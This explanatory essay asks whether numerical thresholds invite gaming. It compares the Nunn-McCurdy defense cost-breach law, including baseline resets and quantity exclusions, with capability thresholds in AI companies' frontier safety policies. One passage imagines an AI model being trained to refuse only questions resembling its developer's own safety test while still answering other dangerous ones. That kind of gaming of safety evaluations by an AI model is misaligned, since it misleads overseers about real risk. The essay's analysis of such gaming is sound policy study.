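# Whether numerical thresholds in AI safety policies invite gaming, judged by the record of US defense cost-breach law

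## What is a numerical tripwire, and how does one work in defense law and in AI safety policies?

A tripwire, or threshold, is a level set in advance that triggers a stated consequence when a measured quantity reaches it. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have used the idea in documents called frontier safety policies. In these policies, a company describes dangerous abilities that a future model might have, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards those abilities would require. The US Congress has had a tripwire for weapons spending since 1982 in the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Department of Defense to report programs whose cost per unit grows by more than a fixed percentage. Programs with the largest overruns now face termination unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that they should continue.

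People who work under a threshold can avoid crossing it by keeping the underlying problem small or by keeping the reported figure small. The second is gaming. AI policies are about three years old and offer little history on how often gaming happens, while the defense law offers more than four decades.

Any tripwire has five parts:

- The **measure** is the quantity that someone tracks.
- The **reference point** is the starting figure from which change counts.
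- The **trigger level** is the amount of change, or the absolute level, that sets off the consequence.
- The **consequence** is what must then happen.
- The **exit** is the permitted way to carry on without suffering the consequence in full.

How tightly a tripwire constrains a manager depends heavily on who controls each part. A 25% limit is much less binding if the manager chooses the starting estimate and the exceptions than if someone else does.

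### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

In the early 1980s the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile system and other prominent weapons ran well over their expected cost. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy responded with a reporting rule. According to the Congressional Research Service report *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), McCurdy believed the prospect of a bad reaction from the White House budget office, Congress or the public would force senior Pentagon officials to ask whether a program was worth its new price. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, compared after-the-fact reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks."

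The Act covers the Pentagon's largest projects, which the law calls major defense acquisition programs. A program qualifies if the Secretary of Defense designates it, or if it will eventually spend more than about $525 million on research and development or $3.065 billion on procurement in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). The definition excludes highly sensitive classified programs.

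The measure is unit cost, which the Act tracks in two forms:

Program acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) ÷ number of units

Procurement unit cost = procurement ÷ number of units to be procured

Officials compare each unit cost with a baseline, the estimate in the program's approved plan. The original baseline is the first estimate, which the department prepares before full engineering development begins. The current baseline is the most recently approved one. Congress added the original baseline as a second point of comparison in the defense act for fiscal 2006, because replacing the current baseline could leave past cost growth uncounted.

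The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* sets four trigger levels. Cost growth of at least 15% over the current baseline, or 30% over the original, is a significant breach. Growth of at least 25% over the current baseline, or 50% over the original, is a critical breach. All percentages are in constant dollars, so general inflation does not count.

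A hypothetical program for 100 aircraft has only one baseline, which allows $2 billion for development and $8 billion for procurement. Its program acquisition unit cost is $10 billion ÷ 100, or $100 million. Its procurement unit cost is $8 billion ÷ 100, or $80 million. If the procurement estimate rises to $10.1 billion and nothing else changes, program acquisition unit cost rises 21% to $121 million, which alone would be a significant breach. Procurement unit cost rises 26% to $101 million, which puts the whole program in critical breach because exceeding the threshold on either measure is enough.

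Because program acquisition unit cost is divided by the number of units, cutting an order can raise it even when each unit becomes cheaper to buy. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the Defense Department planned to buy 24,000 Small Diameter Bombs, then cut the order to 12,600 after revising its estimate of how many it would need. The price of buying each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the program's fixed costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so program acquisition unit cost rose by 17%, a significant breach. (Those figures imply fixed costs of roughly $166 million, or about $6,900 a bomb before the cut and $13,200 after it.) Congress later softened one penalty for critical breaches that result mainly from a decision to buy a different number of units.

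A program manager sends a unit cost report each quarter to the service acquisition executive, the senior procurement official of the Army, Navy or Air Force, and must send one immediately if there is reasonable cause to suspect a significant breach. Under the U.S. Code's *Unit cost reports* section, that executive determines whether unit cost has crossed a threshold. If it has, Congress must receive notice within 45 days of the end of the quarter, or of the manager's report if it came mid-quarter. The program office produces every figure used in this process, and a breach would reflect badly on its work.

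The consequences depend on the kind of breach. For a significant breach, the U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* requires only that the department send Congress a detailed Selected Acquisition Report. The report must give the reasons for the cost increase, the steps to control further growth, and the names of the officers responsible for managing the program and its costs. The department may not commit new money to the program's major contracts until the report has been before Congress for 30 days of continuous session.

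A critical breach requires far more work. The Secretary of Defense must find the root cause and assess the cost of finishing the program as planned, the cost with reduced requirements, the cost of alternatives, and how much money other programs would lose. The Secretary must then terminate the program or, within 60 days of the date the acquisition report is due, send Congress a written certification. Termination has been the presumption since 2009. The certification must state that the program is essential to national security and that no acceptable alternative would cost less. The Congressional Research Service also lists findings that the Pentagon's cost assessment director considers the new estimate reasonable, that the program has priority over those that will lose money to it, and that its management can control further cost growth.

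Once a program is certified, the department must restructure it to address the cause of the cost growth. In most cases, the department must also withdraw the program's last milestone approval, the formal permission to enter its current phase. New contract actions then need special approval until the program regains that permission. The Secretary's certification can come as many as 255 days after a manager first reasonably believes there is a critical breach, or 285 days around budget season.

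### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a company's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies as of December 2025. Nine of them had capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. California now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds.

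Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began the practice with its first policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has the same five parts as the defense law, though some are hard to find.

A tripwire in an AI safety policy depends on what a model can do, or can help people do. Company experts judge this from evaluations and other evidence. Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will decide the matter, and writes that it cannot yet do so in much detail.

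Only some of the thresholds have reference points. The one for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that reference point, each generation of models would raise the standard by which Anthropic judged the next.

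The trigger levels are mostly described in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with catastrophic results. "Significantly" has no unit of measurement. The threshold for automated research is the closest to a numerical one. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. But this threshold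 still requires judgment, because Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling and has to decide what caused it.

The policy lists consequences in two columns. The first contains Anthropic's own plans, such as keeping filters that block dangerous requests at least as strong as its existing ones. The second contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow unconditionally on its own. Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether its models have crossed a threshold. The original policy was more direct. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

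At the exit, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the danger anyway, the company's Board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

| Part | Who controls it under the Nunn-McCurdy Act | Who controls it under Anthropic's policy |
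|---|---|---|
| Measure | Congress sets the formulas; the program office supplies the estimates | Anthropic's staff |
| Reference point | The Defense Department, within limits that Congress sets | Anthropic |
| Trigger level | Congress | Anthropic's Board, on a proposal from management |
| Consequence | Congress; the Defense Department carries it out | Anthropic |
| Exit | The Secretary of Defense | Management, in some cases with the Board and the Trust |

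The Pentagon cannot change the 25% threshold, so program officials who want to avoid a critical breach without controlling costs have to change the cost estimate or the baseline. Anthropic has less need for such indirect methods because its Board can amend the threshold directly. The checks on that power are mostly consultation and publicity. The Board must consult the Trust, and the company must publish each new version of its policy with a log of changes. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

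### Where the numbers are

Most companies word their capability thresholds much as Anthropic does. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, calls its thresholds "qualitative" and defends them as more flexible while the science is young. Some thresholds do contain figures. Magic, which develops coding models, counts a model as dangerous if, among other things, it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold. OpenAI's top threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. In practice, these thresholds still work like qualitative ones, because someone has to estimate the cost reduction or the speedup from indirect evidence.

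In AI safety policies, the rules on when to test a model include numbers that a person can simply read off. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model fully assessed, or once six months of other improvements had accumulated. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every quarter, and sooner if performance has grown sixfold, with the amount of computing as one indicator. Microsoft screens its most capable models at least every six months.

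The other place AI safety policies use numbers is in proxy tests, benchmarks whose scores stand in for an ability that nobody can measure directly. METR says xAI (the maker of the Grok models) and Magic rely most heavily on such benchmarks.

xAI (2025), in the framework that it updated on December 30 of that year, set two conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's reply to a neutral question with its reply under pressure to lie. Both figures describe how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. A model's knowledge of virology could grow without limit and neither number would move. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from that February, had floated a score of 15% on a virology test as an example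 of a threshold, beside an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. The December framework still listed the test but attached no threshold to it.

xAI has dropped both of its release conditions. The framework it put into effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026) still refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures for them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence."

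Magic uses its threshold differently, to decide when to start looking for danger. Once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming skill, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before much further development or any public release. The threshold does not define how much danger is acceptable. METR still counted Magic's policy among the twelve in December 2025.

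### The case for numbers, and Goodhart's law

When a threshold is a number, everyone knows in advance where the line is, and an outsider can check whether a company has crossed it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The lapse was trivial, and the company thought the interval was ambiguously defined, but comparing dates was enough to reveal it. A threshold defined in words was much harder to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". No reader could check that conclusion in the same way. European regulators also seem to prefer thresholds that can be measured, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI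 asks signatories to define risk tiers this way.

The counterargument is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. In its usual short form, the law holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. A figure is informative because it moves together with something people care about. When a penalty is attached to the figure, people look for the easiest way to move it, which may do nothing for the thing they care about and need not involve lying. Unit cost falls when a program plans to buy more units, because fixed costs are spread over more units, even if the program is run no better. An AI company could lower its model's rate of answers to restricted questions by building better filters, but it could also train the model to refuse questions that resemble those on the company's own test, while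 it still answers other dangerous questions.

A proxy can also be a poor measure even if no one games it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger of an AI pursuing harmful goals of its own. If so, xAI would have learned little about loss of control even from a score that no one had gamed. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 for a related reason, that they may miss new risks or trigger warnings too early.

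Thresholds described in words avoid some of this, since there is no score to aim at. But someone still has to decide whether a model fits the description, and under Anthropic's policy the people who decide work for the company, which benefits if they find that it doesn't.

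## How did defense programs stay below the cost threshold without controlling cost?

Officials mostly did this by replacing the baseline from which cost growth was measured. Until 2006 the Nunn-McCurdy Act counted growth only from a program's current baseline, so each new baseline reset recorded growth to zero. Officials could also leave out growth that came from buying fewer units, change the mix of what they bought, or remove a program from the law's coverage. These practices were all legal, and some were sensible. There is good evidence of how much cost growth they kept out of reports to Congress, but much less evidence of how often officials used them in order to escape the threshold.

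### How re-baselining worked

The original 1982 Act measured cost growth from a moving reference point. This was a program's first report to Congress or the annual report for the previous fiscal year, whichever came later, so in most years the figure was recent. In principle, a program's unit cost could have grown 14% a year under this rule, more than tripling in a decade, without a breach. According to the Congressional Research Service, in 1994 Congress replaced the annual report with the estimate in the program's approved plan.

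After that, the reference point moved only when a senior acquisition official, not the program manager, approved a new baseline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) that officials replaced baselines when requirements changed, when a program entered a new phase, or when they restructured it. Costs or delays beyond certain limits were also grounds for a new baseline.

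The Pentagon's internal rules made an early reset of the baseline more likely. Cost growth of 10% normally counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the program then had 90 days to get back within its limits, get new ones approved, or start a broader review of the baseline (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, 2010, *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment on Unit-Cost-Growth*). A program that was 12% over could therefore get a new baseline, which reset its measured growth to zero, before it reached the 15% threshold set by Congress.

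Suppose a program's original baseline is $100 million per unit, and officials approve a new baseline after each of the first two increases:

| Unit cost | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | none | none |
| $114 million, then a reset | 14.0% | 14% |
| $130 million, then a reset | 14.0% | 30% |
| $148 million | 13.8% | 48% |

Before 2006, only the middle column counted toward a breach, so Congress would have received no breach notice for this program, even though the weapon cost 48% more than its first estimate. Because the increases compound, five increases of 14.9% would double the unit cost.

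The right-hand column shows growth over the original baseline, which also counts under the post-2006 rule. At $130 million, that growth reaches 30%, a significant breach. At $148 million, the program is two percentage points short of a critical breach, so the Secretary of Defense would not have to certify or terminate it until the cost reached $150 million.

Officials can revise the original baseline only after a critical breach. If they moved it to $150 million, the next critical breach would come at $187.5 million, nearly 90% above the first estimate.

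### What Congress received

GAO analyzed more than 650 Selected Acquisition Reports from 1996 to 2003, which are the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress on its major programs. Of the 81 programs in the 2003 reports, 49 had been through more than one reset. The F/A-22 fighter had been through fourteen since 1992, and the DDG 51 destroyer eleven since 1988.

For six programs, GAO compared the cost growth reported to Congress with the growth since the original baseline. The figures below are for procurement unit cost in constant dollars.

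| Program | Reported: change since latest baseline | Not reported: change since original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4.1% over 34 months | +207.9% over 174 months |
| Army medium trucks | −4.7% over 7 months | +154.5% over 177 months |
| V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft | +6.0% over 20 months | +132.5% over 212 months |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | −3.7% over 87 months | +125.5% over 254 months |
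| H-1 helicopter upgrades | −1.0% over 20 months | +101.5% over 87 months |
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% over 4 months | +72.4% over 143 months |

Four of these six programs appeared to be getting cheaper, even though all six had already passed the 50% limit that was adopted later. GAO chose the six as examples, so they don't show how the average program performed.

In the worked example above, each cost increase is less than 15%, but some real programs had larger ones, and resetting the baseline could hide even a single increase above the threshold. The F/A-22's program acquisition unit cost rose 27% in the year before one of its reports, but the report showed no change because it measured from a baseline three months old. The unit cost of Force XXI Battle Command, an Army battlefield communications system, rose 73% in a year, and the reported change was also zero. For the Stryker armored vehicle,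 the increase was 21% and the reported change was 1.3%.

Congress often learned late that a program had reset its baseline. No law or policy required the Pentagon to announce the change, so it usually first appeared in the next annual report. The nine programs that changed baselines between April 2003 and April 2004 took an average of six months to report it. A new baseline for the DD(X) destroyer was approved in April 2002 but did not reach Congress until April 2003, after members had passed a defense budget without seeing it. The Pentagon also classified about half of the reports, though generally only one of the eighteen sections contained anything secret, so congressional staff without clearances could not read even the cost figures.

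The reports did include each program's cumulative cost history, but only in dollars not adjusted for inflation. By that measure, the F/A-18E/F fighter's unit cost had barely risen, from $94.6 million to $94.9 million. In constant 2005 dollars, it had risen 37%, from $70.2 million to $96 million. The most likely explanation is that the first estimate allowed for more inflation than occurred, so real costs could grow while the unadjusted figure hardly changed.

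The Pentagon accepted all of GAO's recommendations. It objected only that readers might conclude it had broken the law, and GAO revised most of the wording to make clear that the missing information went beyond what Congress had required.

### When a reset is reasonable

Program managers need a baseline they can use. If costs are already 60% above the estimate, another 5% will hardly stand out, and managers can't tell from the old figure whether this year's work is going well. GAO itself wrote that a new baseline serves "an important management control purpose" once the old goals can no longer be met.

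The strongest case for a reset is that the purchase has changed. If the military asks for an aircraft with a longer range, the price of the earlier design is no longer a fair comparison. The Pentagon later cited the Global Hawk surveillance drone as an example of a program whose requirements had changed since its baseline. By 2001 its unit cost had grown by almost 70%, but the reported growth was zero. Much of the extra money may have bought a better aircraft, but members of Congress still had reason to want to know that each one would cost almost 70% more, and to consider whether they would have approved it at that price. Even when a reset is legitimate, a program can still report the old figure alongside the new one.

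Evasive resets are harder to identify, because the people who ask for them also supply the reasons. GAO ran into this problem in *Information Technology* (2008), which surveyed 24 federal agencies about a random sample of 180 computing projects out of 778. An estimated 48% of the projects had replaced their baselines (margin of error up to 11 percentage points). About half of those had done it at least twice, and one housing department system had done it seven times.

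Agencies, which could give more than one reason for their latest reset, cited changed requirements or scope in 55% of cases and changed funding in 44%. They cited overruns from the project's own performance in only 4%, and overruns from a contractor's performance in 4%. These answers may be honest, but agencies have an incentive to choose the explanation that reflects least on their management. After four resets, the Coast Guard's Rescue 21 communications system was expected to cost $711 million instead of $250 million and to finish five years late.

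GAO also compared the agencies' rules for resets with five good practices, such as stating valid reasons for a reset and validating the new estimate. No agency fully met all five, and thirteen did not require validation. The Pentagon did better than most, with a policy that fully covered validation, documentation and the reasons for a reset.

The computing study found that resets were common even where the Nunn-McCurdy Act did not apply, so a large number of them does not prove that managers were avoiding the Act's thresholds. About a quarter of the computing projects had more than one reset, compared with 60% of the weapons programs in 2003, but weapons take longer to build and routinely get new baselines when they change phase. The computing projects also had a threshold of their own, since the White House budget office expected agencies to achieve 90% of their cost and schedule goals.

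### The 2006 amendment as a natural experiment

The amendment that added the original baseline became law in January 2006, and the Pentagon first applied it in its December 2005 reports, released in April 2006. By then the amendment had barely changed the programs or their costs, so if baseline resets had been hiding cost growth, the number of breaches should have jumped at once.

Reported breaches rose when the law began measuring cost growth against a program's original baseline as well as its current one. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counts two breaches in 2003, seven in 2004 and 17 in 2005. Thirteen of those 17 were breaches of the original baseline. Two of the 17 involved both baselines, so between eleven and thirteen existed only because of the new rule. Under the old rule, 2005 would have had four to six breaches, in line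 with the previous two years. According to a Pentagon figure cited by the Congressional Research Service, the change put eleven programs into significant breach.

Gansler and colleagues give a much larger number, reporting that 40 of the 85 major programs had grown enough to breach a threshold. Of those 40, 25 were more than 50% above their original baselines, but the Pentagon did not report these 25 as breaches because of a grandfathering rule in the amendment. The amendment was meant to stop baseline resets from hiding growth, yet it replaced the original baseline with the current one for any program that was already more than 50% over on January 6, 2006.

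As a result, moderate overruns became public while the worst ones stayed hidden. In the worked example, a program at $148 million in January 2006 would have had to report a significant breach. Suppose instead that officials had reset its baseline at $148 million and its cost had then risen to $151 million. The program would have been 51% above its original baseline, but the law would have exempted it. Its growth on paper would have dropped to 2%, measured from the new baseline. Congress presumably wanted to spare the Secretary of Defense from making some 25 certifications at once.

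Without the 25 forgiven programs, 15 of the 40 remain, which is close to GAO's 17. The difference probably comes from how breaches were counted. GAO counted breaches over a calendar year and could include the same program twice if a significant breach became critical, and the Pentagon later restated some of its data. Only three of GAO's 17 breaches in 2005 were critical, as one would expect if the law had grandfathered most of the programs above 50%. The Congressional Research Service also cites a House committee's count of 36 programs in breach in the first report after the law. That equals the 25 forgiven programs plus the 11 that the amendment newly put in breach, so the committee probably included programs that the Pentagon was allowed to leave out.

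Other explanations for the 2005 jump don't fit as well. Breaches also peaked in 2001 and 2009, when new presidents took office and the Pentagon skipped its usual annual reports. In 2001 the new leadership also decided to budget for several programs at higher, independent cost estimates. But no new president took office in 2005. A sudden surge in real costs would probably have increased breaches of the current baseline too, but there were at most six of those, compared with seven breaches in the previous year.

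The jump also included growth that had built up over many years and that the new rule counted all at once. The yearly total then fell to ten in 2006, five in 2007 and four in 2008. Seven of the ten breaches in 2006 involved both baselines, so the old rule would have counted them too. Gansler and colleagues list six programs whose costs had grown more than 15% by 2005 and that went on to breach in 2006 or 2007, including the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle.

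The amendment provides strong evidence that resets had been hiding cost growth from Congress. It provides only weak evidence about motives, because a program whose requirements had changed for good reasons would also have ended up well above its original baseline. There is also little evidence that the new rule reduced costs. Breaches fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two in 2011–2015, but the Congressional Research Service lists tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programs among the possible causes. Few analysts credit the Act itself for the slower cost growth.

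### Changing the number of units

The Pentagon could also lower the reported figure by excluding some cost increases. A smaller order can raise unit cost, as it did with the Small Diameter Bomb. In February 1995 the Pentagon adopted a policy of excluding such increases when it decided whether a program had breached the threshold. It also excluded increases that came from added capability.

Between fiscal 2001 and 2003, 17 programs reported breaches. GAO calculated that 25 would have done so without the exclusions. For the 25% threshold alone, the number would have risen from 10 to 19.

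In 2002 the Army cut its order for Comanche helicopters from 1,213 to 650. The program's total cost fell from $37.9 billion to $32.9 billion, but the cost per aircraft rose 62%, from $31.3 million to $50.6 million. The Pentagon attributed 44 percentage points of that increase to the smaller order and reported only the remaining 18%, though GAO's report elsewhere gives the figure as 23%. Both figures were above 15%, so Congress received a report, but below 25%, so the Secretary of Defense did not have to certify the program.

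Unit costs had risen 26% for the Joint Strike Fighter and 28% for the MH-60R helicopter, but after adjustment both programs reported increases of about 19%. These two and Comanche were the only adjusted programs to disclose both figures. Eight others reported no breach, including AEHF, a military communications satellite whose 52% increase became a 3% decrease. The three results between 15% and 25% show how heavily reported cost growth depended on a policy the department had written for itself, but they are too few to show that anyone was aiming for that range.

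The policy had a fair argument behind it, because unit cost can rise without any apparent mistake by a program's managers. In 2010 the Army concluded that it needed fewer Excalibur guided artillery shells and cut its order from 30,000 to 6,264. Unit cost rose by nearly 200%, while the program's total cost fell by 36%.

But a smaller order often results from an overrun. If each ship costs more than planned and the budget stays the same, the Navy has to buy fewer ships. Leaving out the effect of that cut therefore also leaves out part of the overrun's effect. GAO had found that of the 41 breaches between 1997 and 2009 in which programs cited a change in quantity, 26 involved a decrease.

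Programs could also blame a breach on a change in quantity when there were other causes. The Pentagon's summary attributed the 2009 breach of the DDG-1000 destroyer to a cut from ten ships to three, and said poor performance was not the cause. The department's root cause analysis also noted that the ship depended on ten new technologies, four of them immature when the program began. The Apache Block III helicopter program blamed its breach on 56 newly built aircraft, which cost more than the old ones it was rebuilding. Independent estimates indicated that the program would have had a critical breach even without the new aircraft.

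In the defense act for fiscal 2012, Congress wrote a narrower rule for programs whose unit cost rose because the number of units ordered changed. A program in critical breach can keep its milestone approval if its unit cost would have risen by no more than 5% over the current baseline or 10% over the original had the quantity stayed the same. The Secretary must also find that the quantity did not change because of rising costs, delays or trouble meeting requirements. The breach still counts, and the department must still report the full increase to Congress. This is a considerable improvement on the 1995 policy, which let the department subtract the increase due to the quantity change before reporting.

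GAO also applied the 30% and 50% limits to development costs alone, which do not depend on the size of the order, using data from 2009. Under this measure, thirteen programs that had never breached would have done so, nine of them critically.

### Leaving the law's reach

Some programs avoided a breach because the Act did not cover them, or stopped covering them. The Small Diameter Bomb crossed the 15% threshold in 2010. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, downgraded it from a major program, so it no longer had to comply. This may have been reasonable, since the bombs had become slightly cheaper to buy. But it shows that even after a program had crossed the threshold, the department could sometimes decide whether the Act applied to it.

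Congress has also brought a program back under reporting rules it had left. The Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle, a family of rockets for launching military satellites, had passed into a phase in which it no longer faced the same reporting rules. When the defense act for fiscal 2012 brought it back, it immediately had a critical breach because of cost growth that had already occurred.

Other exclusions are broader. As of 2011, programs run by the Missile Defense Agency did not report Nunn-McCurdy breaches, and GAO had recommended that the agency set cost baselines and tell Congress when it departed from them. The defense act for fiscal 2016 created a faster "middle tier" route for prototypes and equipment that the Pentagon expects to complete within about five years. The legal definition of a major program leaves out projects on this route, however expensive they are. The exception was meant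 to speed up projects, and a project can benefit from it without anyone having tried to avoid cost reporting.

Averaging costs across a covered program can also hide growth in parts of it. The first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had procurement cost growth of 22.9% and 24.0% since the fiscal 2008 budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the multi-ship program they belonged to had not breached as a whole. Since the fiscal 2009 defense act, the Secretary of Defense has been able to designate parts of a program for separate reporting, but is not required to.

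### Whether managers meant to avoid the threshold

The closest thing to an admission comes from a Marine Corps helicopter program. In October 2008 the trade publication *Inside the Navy* reported that the program had cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58. The Congressional Research Service relays the program manager's reported explanation that this was "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach." The article's headline referred to newly built helicopters, and cutting these would lower the average cost per helicopter if they cost more than rebuilt ones, as they did in the Apache program. The H-1 upgrade program, which included the AH-1Z, had a significant breach that year but not a critical one.

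The rest of the evidence is indirect. A Pentagon memorandum of July 2007 barred officials from revising a current baseline to avoid a breach, and a 2008 policy narrowed the permitted grounds for a reset. Leaders probably issued the ban because they thought the practice was real, or at least tempting, but the ban does not show how common it was. Gansler and colleagues report only an opinion, that "many believe" the department abused resets. GAO's 2005 study documented what Congress was not told but made no finding about motive. So there is good evidence that re-baselining concealed cost growth, and one reported statement that a manager changed an order to stay below a threshold, but no good estimate of how many resets were evasive.

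With enough cases, statistics can reveal avoidance even if nobody admits to it. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril 2019) looked for it in ordinary federal purchases. Below a certain contract value, officials can use a simplified procedure and choose a supplier based on informal quotations. Above it, they generally have to write an evaluation plan, score proposals and negotiate with the leading bidders, who can formally protest the result. The threshold was $100,000 until the government raised it to $150,000 at the start of fiscal 2011.

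Before the change, the number of contracts rose sharply just below $100,000 and dropped just above it. Over about a year after the change, the spike moved to $150,000. This move helps separate the effect of the rule from people's preference for round numbers, which would have led some contracts to cluster at $100,000 anyway.

Carril found little sign that officials were splitting large purchases into smaller ones. The spike looked almost the same among offices and firms that had done only one deal with each other in a year. If splitting had been common, the number of contracts should also have fallen when the threshold rose, because officials would have had less need to split. Instead, Carril estimates that the higher threshold led to about 4,100 additional contracts a year. Officials had apparently been trimming some purchases to fit under the old threshold and giving up others altogether,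 so the threshold had affected what the government bought as well as how officials recorded it.

The same test would be hard to run on the Nunn-McCurdy Act. Carril had many thousands of contracts to study, while only about 80 major weapons programs report at any one time, and resets erase much of the cost growth a researcher would want to plot.

Carril also found that contracts under heavier scrutiny performed worse. When contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 became eligible for the simpler procedure, cost overruns fell by about $2,800 on average, or 32%. Delays fell by nearly six days, or 7%, and officials made fewer changes after signing. An index combining five measures showed a small improvement of about 0.03 standard deviations.

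Part of this difference could come from a change in which contracts officials signed. Carril thinks this explains little of it, partly because the result holds after controlling for the product and the office that bought it. The measures also track how smoothly a contract ran rather than the quality of what the government bought, although the two were correlated in a sample of computing projects that had separate ratings.

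If Carril is right, many officials who stayed below the threshold were avoiding a procedure that did the government little good. Carril uses a model to estimate that complying cost an average of $12,800 per contract, more than 8% of a $150,000 purchase, and that officials who shared their agency's goals handled over 82% of the transactions. Clustering below a threshold is therefore evidence of avoidance, but not necessarily of bad faith or waste. A program manager who cuts an order to escape a critical breach may likewise believe that the weapon is worth having and that months of review would only delay it and raise its cost.

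The comparison has limits. The purchasing rule adds work before anyone has done anything wrong, and it applies to purchases small enough that a mistake costs little. Under Nunn-McCurdy, the Pentagon notifies Congress of a breach when a program costing billions has already missed its estimate. The buyer and seller in a small contract must also agree on an actual price, whereas a weapon's unit cost is for years largely a forecast, prepared by the office whose program is at stake.

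## Were the initial cost estimates too low, and was the threshold to blame?

The first estimates were too low on average. They had been too low for decades before 1982, so the Nunn-McCurdy Act did not create the problem. A threshold measured from the first estimate gives officials a reason to estimate high, but they must first compete for money, which gives them a reason to estimate low.

### How much costs grew

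Most long-run studies measure cost growth from milestone B (milestone II in older studies), the Pentagon's decision to begin full engineering development. The estimate approved then is in effect the original baseline, so a later reset does not hide cost growth in these studies.

The studies also use constant dollars. Nearly all of them adjust for changes in quantity, which the Act does not do. Manufacturers become more efficient with practice, so the average cost of a unit falls as the order grows. Researchers estimate how fast it falls, then calculate what each unit would have cost if the Pentagon had bought the number it first planned. Suppose a program planned to buy 100 aircraft at $80 million each but bought 50 at $100 million each. If doubling the order cuts the average cost by 10%, each aircraft would have cost $90 million at the planned quantity. Cost growth is then 25% before the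 adjustment and 12.5% after it.

*Post–Milestone B Funding Climate and Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2017) found that this adjustment lowered measured growth for about half of programs and raised it for the other half. David McNicol is an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. He wrote or led most of the IDA studies discussed here.

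*Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* (2006), by the research organization RAND, found a "systematic bias toward underestimating costs." The average program cost 46% more than its milestone B estimate, according to a RAND summary that DefenceTalk republished. *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2007) added unfinished programs and found no significant improvement in development costs over three decades. The IDA figures in the table come from *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005) and *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018).

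| Study | Programs | Cost measured | Adjusted for quantity? | Average growth since milestone B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven studies that Gansler and colleagues reviewed | Various, 1946–2003 | Total | Yes, by differing methods | 14% to 223% |
| *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* (one of the seven) | Completed programs from about 30 years | Total | Yes | 46% |
| Younossi and colleagues | 46 completed, 33 ongoing | Development, five years after milestone B | Yes | About 50% in the 1970s, 35% in the 1980s, 50% in the 1990s |
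| McNicol and colleagues, 2005 | 138, from fiscal 1970–1997 | Procurement | Yes, and partly for changes in capability | 30% through 1973, then 16–18% |
| McNicol, 2018 | 45 completed, from fiscal 1987–2002 | Development and procurement, per unit | Yes | 37% |

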